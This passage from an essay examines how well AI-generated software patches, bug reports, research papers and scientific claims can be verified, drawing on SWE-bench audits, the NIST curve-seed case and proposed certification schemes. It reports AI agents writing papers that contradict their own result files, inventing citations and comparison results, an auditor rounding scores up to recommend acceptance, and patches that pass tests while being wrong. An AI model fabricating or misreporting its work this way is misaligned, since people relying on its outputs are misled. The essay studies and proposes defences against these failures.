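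The 68 patches that failed the developers' own tests are the clearest errors, so at least 8% of the passing patches in the PatchDiff sample were wrong. A patch that behaves differently from the official fix may be wrong, or it may be another good solution. PatchDiff inspected 77 of its suspicious patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. This is the oracle problem again, because the original report often doesn't specify what the program should do where the two patches differ. Strengthened tests can also reject correct patches. SWE-ABS first had to repair its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks, because they required some peculiarity of the official fix. The true share of wrong patches is probably a good deal higher than 8%, but nobody can give a precise figure without deciding what hundreds of vague reports meant.

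All of this can happen just because a model stops when the tests pass, even if it never tampers with them or writes code that recognises them. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents worked towards AI-generated tests. Of the patches that passed these tests, 21.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33.0% of GPT-4o's failed the benchmark's hidden tests. When the agents could use the generated tests to revise their patches, more patches passed them, but the shares of those that failed the hidden tests rose to 25.5% and 35.9%. Both models are old now, and the rises are small.

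Tests also often make the opposite error and reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%). In one case, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so a correct patch fails unless it happens to use that name. OpenAI had picked tasks that a model struggled with, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. But even if every other task is sound, the 82 flawed ones make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also reproduce some of the official fixes from memory, which helps them pass tests that require a particular name.

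OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation (OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so thin that an incomplete patch passes. Human reviewers found this to be the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks.

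Researchers still build on both benchmarks. Ma and colleagues wrote formal specifications for all 500 Verified tasks. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which draws on the Pro tasks after screening out those with weak tests, measures how well AI-written tests tell correct patches from incorrect ones. Wu and colleagues report that the best system wrote tests that failed on the original code and passed on the official fix for 59% of the tasks. Its tests also matched the benchmark's own labels on every other patch in the sample for only 9% of the tasks.

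### What AI-written tests have found

AI-written tests are more convincing when they fail than when they pass. Naziri and colleagues tested ten programs, including PostgreSQL, PyTorch and two major compilers, and reported 180 bugs to the developers. The developers have confirmed 109, including 44 that other people had also reported, and rejected 3. The other 68 are pending. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions. The other 156 were wrong results, which a crash detector would have missed.

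Of the 112 reports with a verdict, 97% held up. That rate depended as much on the researchers as on the agent, because they had an AI system discard false alarms, then read each remaining report and reproduced the bug before sending it. In a separate sample of 30 raw test failures, they judged only 9 to be real bugs. Maaz and colleagues' agent triaged its own failures and produced 984 reports on 100 Python packages. The team reviewed 50 of them, after a model had screened out the weakest fifth, and found 56% valid but only 32% worth sending to a developer. Of the 21 reports that a model gave full marks, 18 were valid. Each valid bug cost about $10.

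Meta had a lower success rate on a harder problem. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses AI-written tests to find faults in code changes that engineers are about to make. A test that passes on the old code and fails on the new proves that the behaviour has changed, but engineers often intend that change. After automatic filtering, Becker and colleagues asked engineers about 41 such cases, and 8 (19.5%) were real faults. Four of these would have caused serious failures, while dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes, so the tests were probably worth having even though most of the alarms were false.

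In all three projects, anyone can rerun the failing input, as with an exploit, but they may still doubt whether the program should have done something else. A developer who receives both the failing input and the sentence of the manual that the program violates has to take little on trust. Naziri and colleagues estimate that documentation states the property behind 78% of their agent's tests. Some tests also remain useful once the bugs are fixed, and projects adopted 46 from the system in *AnyPoC* (2026) to make sure that old faults don't return.

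We learn much less from a clean run than from a failure. *PBT-Bench* (2026) planted bugs in 40 Python libraries, and the best agent's property-based tests found 83% of the bugs. Code that passes such tests may still contain a bug they missed.

### A million passes and one failure

A single reproducible failure can refute a claim about all inputs, but passing tests establishes the claim only if the tests cover every input. Random tests support a weaker claim about how often a program fails. A program that fails on 0.3% of inputs has a 0.997^1000, or about 5%, chance of passing 1,000 independent random tests. So after 1,000 passes with no failures, we can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. This assumes that the oracle detects failures, and it applies only to the kinds of input that the generator produces.

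*I checked Clojure's core with Lean and differential testing* (Yamashita, 2026) shows both the strength and the limit of differential testing. Yamashita ran 3 million random operations on the standard lookup table in Clojure, a programming language, and on Java's, and found no mismatches. Yet Clojure's table has a bug, because Clojure treats certain keys of different types as equal, and deleting an entry with a key that equals its own but has a different type can make another entry impossible to find. The random keys evidently never included the combination that triggers the bug.

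Another bug, from 2010, affected a kind of Clojure list that stores its numbers in blocks of 32. The code that adds them up must work out where each new block starts. Dropping the first number and adding up the rest works for a list of 65,504 numbers but never finishes for one of 65,505. A tester could have tried every length up to 65,504 and seen nothing wrong. Reading the code shows that the program will never finish, which waiting could not prove. A wrong constant turns position 65,536 into position 0, so the program goes back to the beginning and adds up the same numbers again.

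Yamashita stated in Lean that each block should start 32 places after the last. Lean found a counterexample for the existing code and proved the statement for a corrected version, for every block position up to about 2.1 billion.

A proof of this kind needs a precise statement to prove, and for ordinary software, writing that statement is often the hard part. Ma and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 solved 94 to 96% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks when it was given a correct formal specification, compared with 85% without one. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one. In a separate test of specification writing, only 56% of its attempts passed an audit by other models. The failed attempts usually covered only part of what the user had asked for.

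## Can a research paper be replaced by something a reader can run?

When a result consists of numbers that a program can compute, the author can share the program, and the reader can run it and compare the numbers. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic settled an old question about cryptography this way.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

Elliptic curves protect a large share of internet traffic. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of curves of the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, where all arithmetic keeps only the remainder on division by a large prime. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains that almost any b should be safe, but someone could in principle engineer one that weakens the encryption. The standard therefore derives b from a 160-bit number called a seed, using a hash function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can choose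 b first and work back to a seed.

Someone could still try many seeds and keep one that happened to give a weak curve. The NSA supplied the seeds without explanation, and it had put a backdoor in another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. When a cryptographer asked about the seeds in 2014, Jerry Solinas of the NSA said he had hashed a humorous English message but forgotten the wording. People spent years trying to guess it, and in 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for it. A speaker on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (2023) predicted that once someone found an English string that generated the seeds, nobody serious would worry about their origin again.

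There was no such string. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) summarizes the seeds' origin as "It's just timestamps." *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the phrase theory, and the model solved it in under 30 minutes. It guessed that the seeds came from a random number generator in a 1990s programming library. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) describes how the model found traces of such a generator in the seeds and ran the generator backwards to its starting value, the time on the computer's clock.

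Anyone can now regenerate the seed of P-256, one of the most widely used elliptic curves. The procedure starts the generator drand48 with the number 871696354, which is how a Unix computer records 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. It then splits the output into 20-byte candidates and tests whether each gives a valid curve. The 1,842nd candidate is the published seed. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) verified this with his own program and listed the results. Six clock readings from 1997 and 1998 produce ten published seeds, five from NIST and five from a related standard.

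The match settles the matter because it is far too unlikely to be a coincidence. There are 2^160 possible seeds, or about 1.5 × 10^48. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, so a searcher who tries 10,000 candidates for each second has about 6 × 10^11 chances to hit the P-256 seed. The probability that any of them does so by luck is about 4 × 10^−37. Trying a million other generators would raise it only to 4 × 10^−31, and the method also matches nine more seeds. Readers don't have to follow Claude's reasoning or trust Anthropic to accept the result. Until then, the best evidence was the testimony of the person who had made the seeds, and he had misremembered.

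A reader cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the NSA could have planted a backdoor. The agency could in principle have tried many clock readings and kept a convenient one. Valsorda calculates that it would have had about 2^30 options, or a billion, if it could have chosen any second in a two-year period (about 2^26 seconds) and any of the first 16 (2^4) valid candidates after it. A technique that two cryptographers had described for planting a weak curve relied on 2^70 options, about a trillion times as many.

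The allowance for 16 candidates is there because the same runs of the generator produced 11 other seeds that appear valid but that nobody published, including the 876th candidate in the P-256 run. Neither Valsorda nor Anthropic can explain why they went unpublished. So the case against a backdoor is very strong, but it is still an argument that the reader has to assess. For instance, a billion options would be enough to find a weak curve if weak curves were common, though cryptographers have looked for such a weakness for 25 years without finding one.

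### What the files behind AI-written papers contain

Most AI-written papers require more trust than this. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) compared how such papers look with the work behind them. The researchers gave three AI agents short guidelines and had each one come up with an idea, run experiments and write a paper, three times in each of 13 areas of computer science. The 117 papers cost about $9 each.

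An automatic reviewer that saw only the manuscripts scored them on the 0-to-10 scale of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers by Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 5.45. For comparison, 100 human-written papers that ICLR had accepted averaged 5.59, and 100 that it had rejected averaged 5.34. By this measure, the agent was about as good as a typical human author.

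The researchers then had all three agents review every paper again, this time with access to the code, logs and output files. Two of the researchers also went through each paper and its files. They concentrated on integrity because it can be judged objectively, by checking whether the numbers in the paper match the results file.

| Agent | Score from manuscript alone | Paper disagrees with its files | False references | Too little evidence |
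|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

About 44 of the 117 papers (38%) did not match their own files. Some reported results for comparison methods that the agent had never run. The mismatches also include milder faults, such as a setting in the text that differs from the one in the code, and the "false references" include real papers cited with the wrong details. The manuscript score was a poor guide to these faults. Claude Code's papers scored half a point higher than Codex's but were six times as likely to have mismatches.

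Average scores also fell in the second review, from 5.45 to 4.60 for Claude Code and from 4.93 to 4.51 for Codex. This comparison is less informative because both the reviewers and the material had changed, so some of the drop may reflect stricter reviewers. The mismatch counts don't have this problem. The manuscript-only reviewer also didn't discriminate well between human papers, as its scores for accepted and rejected ones differed by only 0.25 points. Human reviewers' scores differed by 1.52 points, although those scores had helped decide which papers were accepted.

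Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a leading conference. All three models have since been superseded, and their successors may well fabricate less. But agents of the same generation differed greatly, which suggests that a reader can't tell from a paper's polish which kind of agent wrote it, though they can tell from the files if these are released.

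### What developers release

Often they release only some of them. Ding and colleagues, whose survey also ranks fields by how strong their checks are, screened 125 candidate systems and studies and read 26 of them in full. Twenty-four were AI research systems that one could run. For each, they recorded what its developers had made public:

- 83% (20 systems) released code.
- 38% (9 systems) released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.
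- 38% (9 systems) reported some method of checking that a result was new.

Code without its random seeds is often not enough to reproduce a result. Machine-learning experiments use random numbers for tasks such as setting a network's initial weights and shuffling its training data, so the same code can give a different result on each run. The elliptic-curve mystery is an extreme example, because the generator's code was in ordinary programming libraries, but nobody outside the NSA knew that the agency had used it or at what time someone had started it.

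The audit is small. Ding and colleagues had a second person classify the systems, and the two classifiers agreed less often about novelty checks, autonomy and the selection of results than about released files. They therefore call the rates for those three more interpretive categories directional evidence. The 83% figure is firmer than the figure for novelty checks, which may depend on what counts as a check. The overall pattern is the same without the two systems that predate language models.

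Nine of the systems could use their results to choose further experiments without human help. In seven of these, this loop only reran things mechanically. The eighth validated its results, according to its developers, but no outsider had confirmed this. The ninth, the only one whose loop was externally validated, predates language models.

### Packaging the claims with the evidence

Even a careful human author leaves out much of what a reader needs in order to repeat the work. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, measured this with PaperBench, a benchmark based on 23 machine-learning papers. Experts had listed 8,921 requirements for reproducing those papers. Liu and colleagues compared each requirement with the text and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them. For requirements about writing code, the figure was 37.3%. Missing settings, such as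 the rate at which a network learns, made up about a quarter of the gaps. (Such omissions also complicated the training of Faraday, the agent that replicates papers.)

They propose to make the paper a by-product. The main output would be an Agent-Native Research Artifact, a package of files with four layers:

- The *logic* layer lists the claims. Each claim names the experiment that supports it and what would refute it.
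- The *code* layer contains the program with its settings, software versions and random seeds, so that a reader can run it.
- The *exploration* layer records decisions and failed attempts as a branching tree, which allows a reader to see what the researchers tried before the version they reported.
- The *evidence* layer holds the raw outputs, against which a reader can compare every number in a claim.

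A background program can fill in the layers from a researcher's conversations with a coding agent. Another program can convert an existing paper, but it cannot recover details that were left out of the paper.

The package then goes through three levels of checks. The first is mechanical and takes seconds. It confirms, for example, that the experiments cited for each claim exist. At the second, an AI auditor judges whether the cited evidence is relevant and sufficient. At the third, another AI agent tests the central claims on a small scale, checking only whether the effect goes in the stated direction. This agent doesn't see the reported results, so it can't copy them.

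At the second level, a judge replaces the checker. Liu and colleagues planted five errors in each of 23 packages. The auditor found 95 of the 115, including every claim broadened beyond its evidence and every claim that cited a nonexistent experiment. Citations of nonexistent experiments are easy to find, and a fabricated claim with a matching fabricated results file would be a much harder test. But in 17 of the 23 packages, the auditor rounded its average score up just enough to recommend acceptance. Liu and colleagues suggest that models should list faults and leave the verdict to a fixed rule.

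To see whether the format helps, they gave one agent the packages for 15 papers and another agent the original papers and code. Across 150 tasks, weighted by difficulty, the first agent met 64.4% of the requirements and the second met 57.4%. The first did better on eight papers, worse on two and about the same on five. However, the packages also drew on the experts' lists of requirements, which the second agent never saw, so the result shows that fuller information makes replication easier, but not how much of the benefit comes from the format. The agent with the packages still made up results in one of its runs, compared with two for the other agent.

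Google's ScientistOne takes a related approach. Ding and colleagues describe it as a chain-of-evidence system, part of a move towards explicit records of the evidence behind claims. In the Liu package, the chain links a claim to an experiment and then to its raw output. A reader can therefore trace a single claim to the evidence offered for it without reading everything else, and can see that a claim is unsupported if a link is missing. Even when the chain is complete, the reader still has to judge whether the evidence is good.

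### The PROOF Ladder

The astronomer Rory Barnes is concerned with a different risk, that an AI agent will change something in an analysis without the researcher noticing. Suppose a script in step 2 of a project creates a data file that step 8 uses. If an agent later edits the script and doesn't mention it, the result of step 8 no longer corresponds to the code. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, November 2026) proposes the six-level PROOF scale (provenance, reproducibility, openness, oversight and falsifiability) for how well researchers have controlled such risks.

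1. **Self-consistent.** The researchers keep the code and data under version control, which records changes to files, and have tests that cover nearly all the code. The project is still private, so outsiders can't check anything.
2. **Published.** They release the data and declare how they used AI. A reader can examine the data but doesn't have exact instructions for regenerating it.
3. **Reproducible.** They add the instructions, a way to recreate the software environment, and a hash of each file, which serves as a fingerprint. They also attest that they have reproduced the results themselves. A reader can then regenerate the files and compare them, ideally down to the last byte.
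4. **Traceable.** They publish the history of every file from the raw observations onwards, including all prompts to the AI and a log of what people did by hand. A reader can trace a figure back to the raw data and look for mistaken assumptions in the prompts.
5. **Regenerated.** They build the analysis again with at least one different AI agent, using the publication as a plan. The new results must fall within ranges that the publication set out in advance.
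6. **Attested.** Independent researchers regenerate the results with several agents and confirm this publicly, in a form that anyone can verify.

The step from Level 3 to Level 5 matters most for finding errors in the code because, as in differential testing, a program written from scratch may not share the original's bugs. Valsorda also wrote his own program for the curve seeds, and since the seeds are exact numbers, he could require an exact match. Two analyses of telescope data will differ slightly even if both are correct, so Barnes has researchers specify how much difference is acceptable. Barnes acknowledges that this is a judgement call, but publishing the ranges lets others criticise them.

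The tests at Level 1 also need to be checked, because a test can run a faulty line of code and still pass. The risk is greater if the same agent wrote both the code and the test. Barnes recommends breaking the code on purpose, for instance by changing a "less than" sign to "greater than", and confirming that a test fails.

Nobody has yet shown that the proposed ladder works in practice. Barnes's supporting software covers only the first three levels, and Barnes says it remains an open question whether checking AI-run analyses takes less effort than doing the work without AI. Level 6 would probably be reserved for claims such as the discovery of life on another world. A lower level is still useful if researchers state it, because readers then know which checks they can carry out.

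### When the number is right and the conclusion is wrong

The claim about the curve seeds was about the numbers themselves, so regenerating the numbers established it. In most papers, the numbers are evidence for a claim about something else, such as whether a training method works or how a star evolves. Rerunning the code confirms that it produces the stated number, but the data may still be bad, the experiment may not test the claim, or the authors may have misinterpreted the number.

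Only 5% of Codex's papers disagreed with their files, so a reader who compared the numbers would have found almost nothing wrong. Yet 41% offered too little evidence for their conclusions. Some used a single small dataset, and others compared two methods that depend on chance using only one random seed for each. Publishing that seed lets a reader reproduce the comparison exactly, but the other method might win with a different seed. Zhang and colleagues also found that all three agents tended to compare their methods with old ones, even when their own papers mentioned newer ones. A rerun would confirm the improvement over the old method but not show whether the new method beats the current best one.

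Selective reporting is harder to spot. Suppose a researcher tries 20 useless variants of a method, and each has a 5% chance of looking successful by luck. The chance that at least one looks successful is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the researcher publishes the code and seed for only one lucky variant, every reader who runs it will reproduce the success. Readers could see the other 19 attempts in the exploration layer of the package that Liu and colleagues designed, if the record is complete. But a dishonest researcher could leave them out, and Liu and colleagues say their system does not yet have the protections it would need against deliberate abuse.

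Ding and colleagues list four reasons an AI-written paper may not be a discovery: a weak baseline, a run that nobody can reproduce, an invented citation, or a result picked afterwards from many attempts. Rerunning the code directly addresses only the second. They also mention A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of inorganic compounds. Critics later questioned how it had identified those compounds. Running the same identification software on the same measurements would not have answered their criticism.

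These formats have limits, which their designers acknowledge. Liu and colleagues leave significance, novelty and taste to human reviewers, and have tested their package only on machine learning. Barnes writes that even Level 6 "does *not* imply the results correctly describe the universe", because the observations may be corrupt, the researchers may have misunderstood something, or several AI agents may have introduced the same bug. Scientists still need new, independent experiments to find out whether a model of nature is right.

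## Which kinds of finding have no certificate?

How firmly anyone can check a finding depends largely on the kind of claim it makes. In their survey of AI research systems, Ding and colleagues rank the available checks in eight tiers, based on whether passing a check means the claim is true and how hard it is for an AI system to pass without being right.

| Tier | What does the checking | Example |
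|---|---|---|
| I | A sound formal verifier | Lean accepts a proof |
| II | Executable tests | A program returns the expected outputs |
| III | A physical measurement or a simulator | An instrument measures a film that a robot made |
| IV | Cited sources | A literature review points to the papers behind each statement |
| V | A learned or proxy reward | A model trained to grade work scores a new result |
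| VI | Human experts | A specialist reads an agent's analysis |
| VII | Agreement among AI agents, or their logs | Several agents debate and settle on an answer |
| VIII | A model's own judgement | A language model rates its own paper |

Theorem proving is at the top because it has what Ding and colleagues call "a free, sound oracle", which they say almost no other field has. Most AI research relies on weaker checks. Of the 26 works they read in full, 17 used human experts to evaluate results, 16 used a language model as a reviewer (some used both), and only 2 used a laboratory test or real-world deployment.

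### Is theorem proving really the exception?

The claim is roughly right about whole fields, but certificates belong to individual findings, and many fields have a few findings that come with one. The clock reading that regenerates the P-256 seed settles a historical question about as firmly as Lean settles a theorem. Expanding a matrix multiplication scheme is about as conclusive, although the survey's tables assign Tier III to mathematical discovery outside formal proof. In both cases someone claims that a certain object exists and then produces it.

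Ding and colleagues come close to this view when they point out that one system can earn different tiers for different claims. For example, follow-up observations can test an AI agent's decision about where to point a telescope, but not its interpretation of a star's spectrum. A well-checked result can lend undeserved credibility to a doubtful interpretation published with it.

Running Lean's kernel, the oracle in theorem proving, takes little compute, but somebody still has to write a formal statement that matches the intended theorem. If an AI writes the statement, Ding and colleagues put that step in Tier V or VIII.

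The middle of the ranking is more debatable. The tables place clinical research in Tier III, while the text treats clinical agents that merely cite evidence as having one of the weaker signals. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar table that calls human review the "gold standard", whereas Ding and colleagues rank it below citation checks because people can be misled. The two tables seem to be based on different strengths. A test is harder to fool than an expert about the thing it checks, but an expert may notice that the test checks the wrong thing. That ability may be more useful for findings that have no sound check at all.

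### Where certificates run out

An exploit proves that a program has a flaw, but nothing similar proves that a product has none. Mathematicians can prove claims about infinitely many cases when those cases are precisely defined. But the claim that a product is secure also covers attacks nobody has thought of and hardware that behaves in ways its designers didn't intend. The usual evidence for such a claim is that a search found no flaws, and the strength of that evidence depends on the searcher's skill. Much of alignment research has this problem because it is about whether an AI system will ever behave dangerously.

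A claim of novelty has the same form, since it says that no earlier paper contains the result. One such paper would refute it, but failing to find one is weaker evidence, because the paper may be in another language or describe the idea in different terms. Importance is even harder to certify, because it has no agreed specification and may depend on what other people later do with the result. Benchmarks for research ideas therefore use ratings by people or models, or measure overlap with existing literature. Ding and colleagues warn that a high rating doesn't show that an idea will hold up in an experiment.

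Causal claims are also hard to certify because they compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. A patient who recovers after taking a drug might have recovered without it. A randomised trial gets around this by comparing groups formed by chance, but the reader must trust that the researchers ran the trial properly and that other patients will respond the same way. Even when an effect is real, the explanation for it may be wrong. An AI agent can follow a correct protocol, obtain a genuine measurement and invent a reason for it, because the experiment only shows whether the result occurred. Similarly, an equation that predicts new data well may be one of many that would.

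A forecast has no certificate when someone makes it, because the event that would settle it has not happened. For instance, some agents predict the outcomes of clinical trials. These predictions are meant to help decide whether to run a trial, but the only way to check one is to run the trial. The agents give reasons instead, which a reader can check for coherence. Waiting for the outcome doesn't fully solve the problem. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about three in ten of them don't happen, so a single failure proves little. A long record can show that the forecaster is usually reliable, but the next forecast may still be poor.

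The remaining kind is the interpretation of evidence, which makes up a large part of most papers. A checker can confirm that a cited source exists and contains a certain sentence, but not that the source supports the conclusion. Ding and colleagues give the example of an AI system that points to a real shadow on a chest X-ray but makes the wrong diagnosis. A literature review can likewise describe every study correctly and still reach a false conclusion, perhaps because studies that found no effect were less likely to be published. Other models can't yet check interpretations reliably. In one evaluation that the survey describes, language models acting as judges were less than 55% accurate, and they were weakest at verifying evidence.

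### When the world is the checker

Laboratory science falls between these cases and formal proof. Ding and colleagues describe a robotic laboratory in which the system chooses a recipe for a thin film, makes the film and measures how well it carries charge. If the model predicted a good film and the instrument finds a bad one, the system discards the film. Nothing the model writes can change the reading. But the reading covers only one property of one sample, so it does not certify a conclusion about untested recipes.

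In a recent example from protein design, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reported laboratory evidence that proteins designed with its models had bound to five targets. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), describes the method and results. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins, then specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and screened the candidates. OpenAI worked with the protein company Onava to test 322 designs, of which 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets.

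All 322 had passed the computational screen, but almost nine in ten showed no binding. The screen may have improved the odds, but it could not replace the experiment. This supports a distinction that Ding and colleagues draw between a measurement and a scientific model's confidence in its own prediction. The confidence score reflects how often the model was right on similar cases, and it may not show when a new case is different.

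The 10.9% is lower than the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model. On a computational benchmark, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's latest internal model succeeded, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. These comparisons involve different OpenAI models, and the two laboratory figures come from separate experiments, so they don't establish which system designs better proteins. The benchmark result has not yet been tested in the laboratory.

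Anyone with the sequence of a successful design and a suitable laboratory could make the protein and test it again. In that sense each of the 35 is a certificate, though it is expensive to check and the reader still has to trust the measurement. The hits were spread unevenly across the five targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news item, lists 18 for IL-17A, 8 for VEGF-A, 5 for PD-L1, 3 for IL-7Rα and 1 for TrkA. If the test wrongly reported binding for 1% of the proteins that don't bind, there would be about three false hits among the 322 designs. That would hardly change the overall result, but the claim of success on all five targets depends on the single TrkA protein, which could be one of the three.

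Binding is also only an early step towards a drug. According to oaoage, tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety come later. A protein that binds to its target may also bind to several things it shouldn't.

The dispute over the robotic laboratory A-Lab was about phase identification, which means working out from measurements which crystalline compound a sample contains. A laboratory can make a real sample, measure it accurately and still misidentify it if the instruments cannot detect the feature that distinguishes two compounds. The system cannot detect the error from those measurements alone, but a second kind of measurement reduces the risk. Another autonomous laboratory, which stabilised an unusual form of bismuth oxide, used optical measurements to detect when the material had changed and a separate structural analysis to confirm what it had become.

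### Letting Lean check what follows

Some researchers have tried to bring formal checking to the sciences by separating an argument's premises from the reasoning built on them. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, November 2026) presents a system in which an AI agent turns a scientific question into a mathematical model, lists its assumptions and writes a proof. Lean checks the proof. A human scientist then reads the assumptions and conclusions and approves or rejects them.

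The human is necessary because no amount of data formally proves a general law. Lean can only prove what follows from a law, or from data combined with an assumption such as a probability model. One test problem shows how much that assumption matters. A box holds 50 balls, each black or white. Someone has drawn 10 without replacement, and all were black. In other boxes like it, black balls make up 75% of the total on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. What is the chance that the next ball is black?

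The question doesn't have a unique answer, because many distributions have that mean and standard deviation. Both of the AI agents in the study assumed a beta-binomial distribution, a standard choice with two parameters, a and b. The given figures imply a = 21.3 and b = 7.1. Each black ball drawn adds 1 to a, so the probability is

(a + 10) / (a + b + 10) = 31.3 / 38.4 = 313/384, or about 81.5%.

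Now suppose that of every 24 boxes, 19 contain 40 black balls, 3 contain 30 and 2 contain 25. The mean and standard deviation are unchanged, but Bayes' rule gives about 74.8%. Lean would accept a proof of either answer from the corresponding premise, but choosing between the premises requires knowing something about the boxes.

The same thing happened in another test, where the agents had to estimate how long a cup of coffee takes to cool from 90 °C to 60 °C. One agent arrived at about 22 minutes and the other at 30 to 32, because they had assumed different cups and rates of heat loss. Both had valid proofs. But Lean had certified only that the first agent's cooling time was between about 18 and 35 minutes. The figure of 22 came from ordinary computer arithmetic outside the proof.

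Medvedev and colleagues ran two agents on four such problems, and Lean and the human reviewer eventually accepted all eight proofs. The reviewer had to read only 16 to 97 lines of each, about 13% of the code overall. But these were small problems, and nobody has shown that the share stays this low in ordinary research. Lean checks only that the conclusion follows from the premises, so the reader still has to trust the data, the reviewer's judgement of the premises, and the translation of both into Lean.

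### Arguments that later evidence can overturn

A theorem stays proved, but new evidence can undermine a scientific conclusion even if every step towards it was reasonable. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) introduced a language called Lara for arguments that can be undermined in this way. A new method's score of 0.74 will always be higher than an old method's 0.71, but it stops being good evidence that the new method is better if someone discovers that the researchers tested the two under different conditions.

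In Lara, an author writes each claim in prose and as a formal statement, then adds the evidence, the argument that connects the evidence to the claim, and any objections. A policy sets out what each type of argument requires. For example, an argument from a controlled experiment may have to show that the researchers assigned subjects at random, that the sample was large enough and that the effect holds in other settings. Objections can target the evidence, the conclusion or the step between them.

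The checker first accepts every argument that faces no objection. It marks whatever those arguments attack as defeated, accepts any argument whose attackers have all been defeated, and repeats this until nothing changes. Each claim then receives one of four statuses:

- *Justified* means that at least one complete argument for the claim has survived.
- *Defeated* means that the claim has complete arguments, but all of them have fallen.
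- *Contested* means that no argument for the claim has won, but some remain undecided, for instance because two arguments attack only each other.
- *Gap* means that nobody has supplied a complete argument.

He and Liu give the example of a claim that a method improves accuracy on a certain kind of data. The policy requires evidence about other kinds of data, and at first there is none, so the claim is a gap. The author then supplies that evidence and completes the argument, but also enters an objection from a failed experiment in which the improvement disappeared when the data changed, so the claim is now defeated. The simple comparison of the two scores remains justified throughout.

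A claim's status depends heavily on the policy. The claim in this example was about only one kind of data, and He and Liu acknowledge that requiring evidence about other kinds was a choice. Under a more lenient policy, the same experiments could leave the claim justified. An objection also has no effect until someone enters it, so "justified" means that the claim has survived the objections entered so far. The checker confirms that the arguments and objections follow the policy and correctly derives the status from them. It does not confirm that the evidence is accurate, the policy is sensible, or the formal statement means the same as the prose.

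People still have to place some trust in the checker. He and Liu proved most of their theory about the language in roughly 117,000 lines of Lean, but the program people run is written in Haskell, and He and Liu validated it with tests on 739 inputs.

### Cryptographic certificates

A digital signature shows who sent a message, but not whether its contents are right. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes that AI agents attach a proof that their output or action meets a written condition. The method translates the condition into a formula that equals zero if the condition holds and is positive if it fails. For example, "x equals y" becomes (x − y)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication.

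Suppose an agent may pay a 500-dollar invoice only in full and only to account 7 or account 9. If p is the payment and c is the account, the formula is

(p − 500)² + (c − 7)² × (c − 9)².

Paying 500 dollars to account 7 gives 0 + 0 × 4 = 0, so the payment is allowed. Paying 520 dollars to account 8 gives 400 + 1 × 1 = 401, so it isn't. For a condition this simple, the recipient could do the arithmetic directly. For a long computation, the agent would supply a short cryptographic proof that it knows values that make the formula zero. The recipient could check the proof without repeating the computation and, in some versions, without seeing the agent's private data.

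If the cryptography is secure, such a proof establishes that the encoded condition holds, with a small chance of error. Gabbay stresses that it doesn't show that the policy was wise or that the program translating it had no bugs. The design is still a proposal, and much of the practical work remains.

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar idea with record-keeping. The AI system returns an answer with a proof that it complies with published rules, and an independent program checks the proof. Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, rules, answer, proof and time in a ledger that only allows additions. The user can keep the proof private until an audit, but cannot later substitute a different one.

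Avni and colleagues built examples for tax calculations, self-driving cars and recommendations. They limit the method to rules that a computer can evaluate, which excludes most causal claims and interpretations of evidence. The method also doesn't cover free-form prose or check that the rules are correct and the inputs authentic. A tax bill could therefore come with a valid proof that it was calculated correctly from the income on the form, even if the taxpayer reported only half of their income.

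## Can AI safety research be made checkable?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Many people hope AI researchers will do much of this work, because human researchers are few and slow compared with the pace of AI development. Some alignment claims are easy to check, since anyone can measure, for instance, how often a model gives in to a user who insists on a falsehood. But there is no certificate for the most important claim, that a new and more capable system is safe to deploy.

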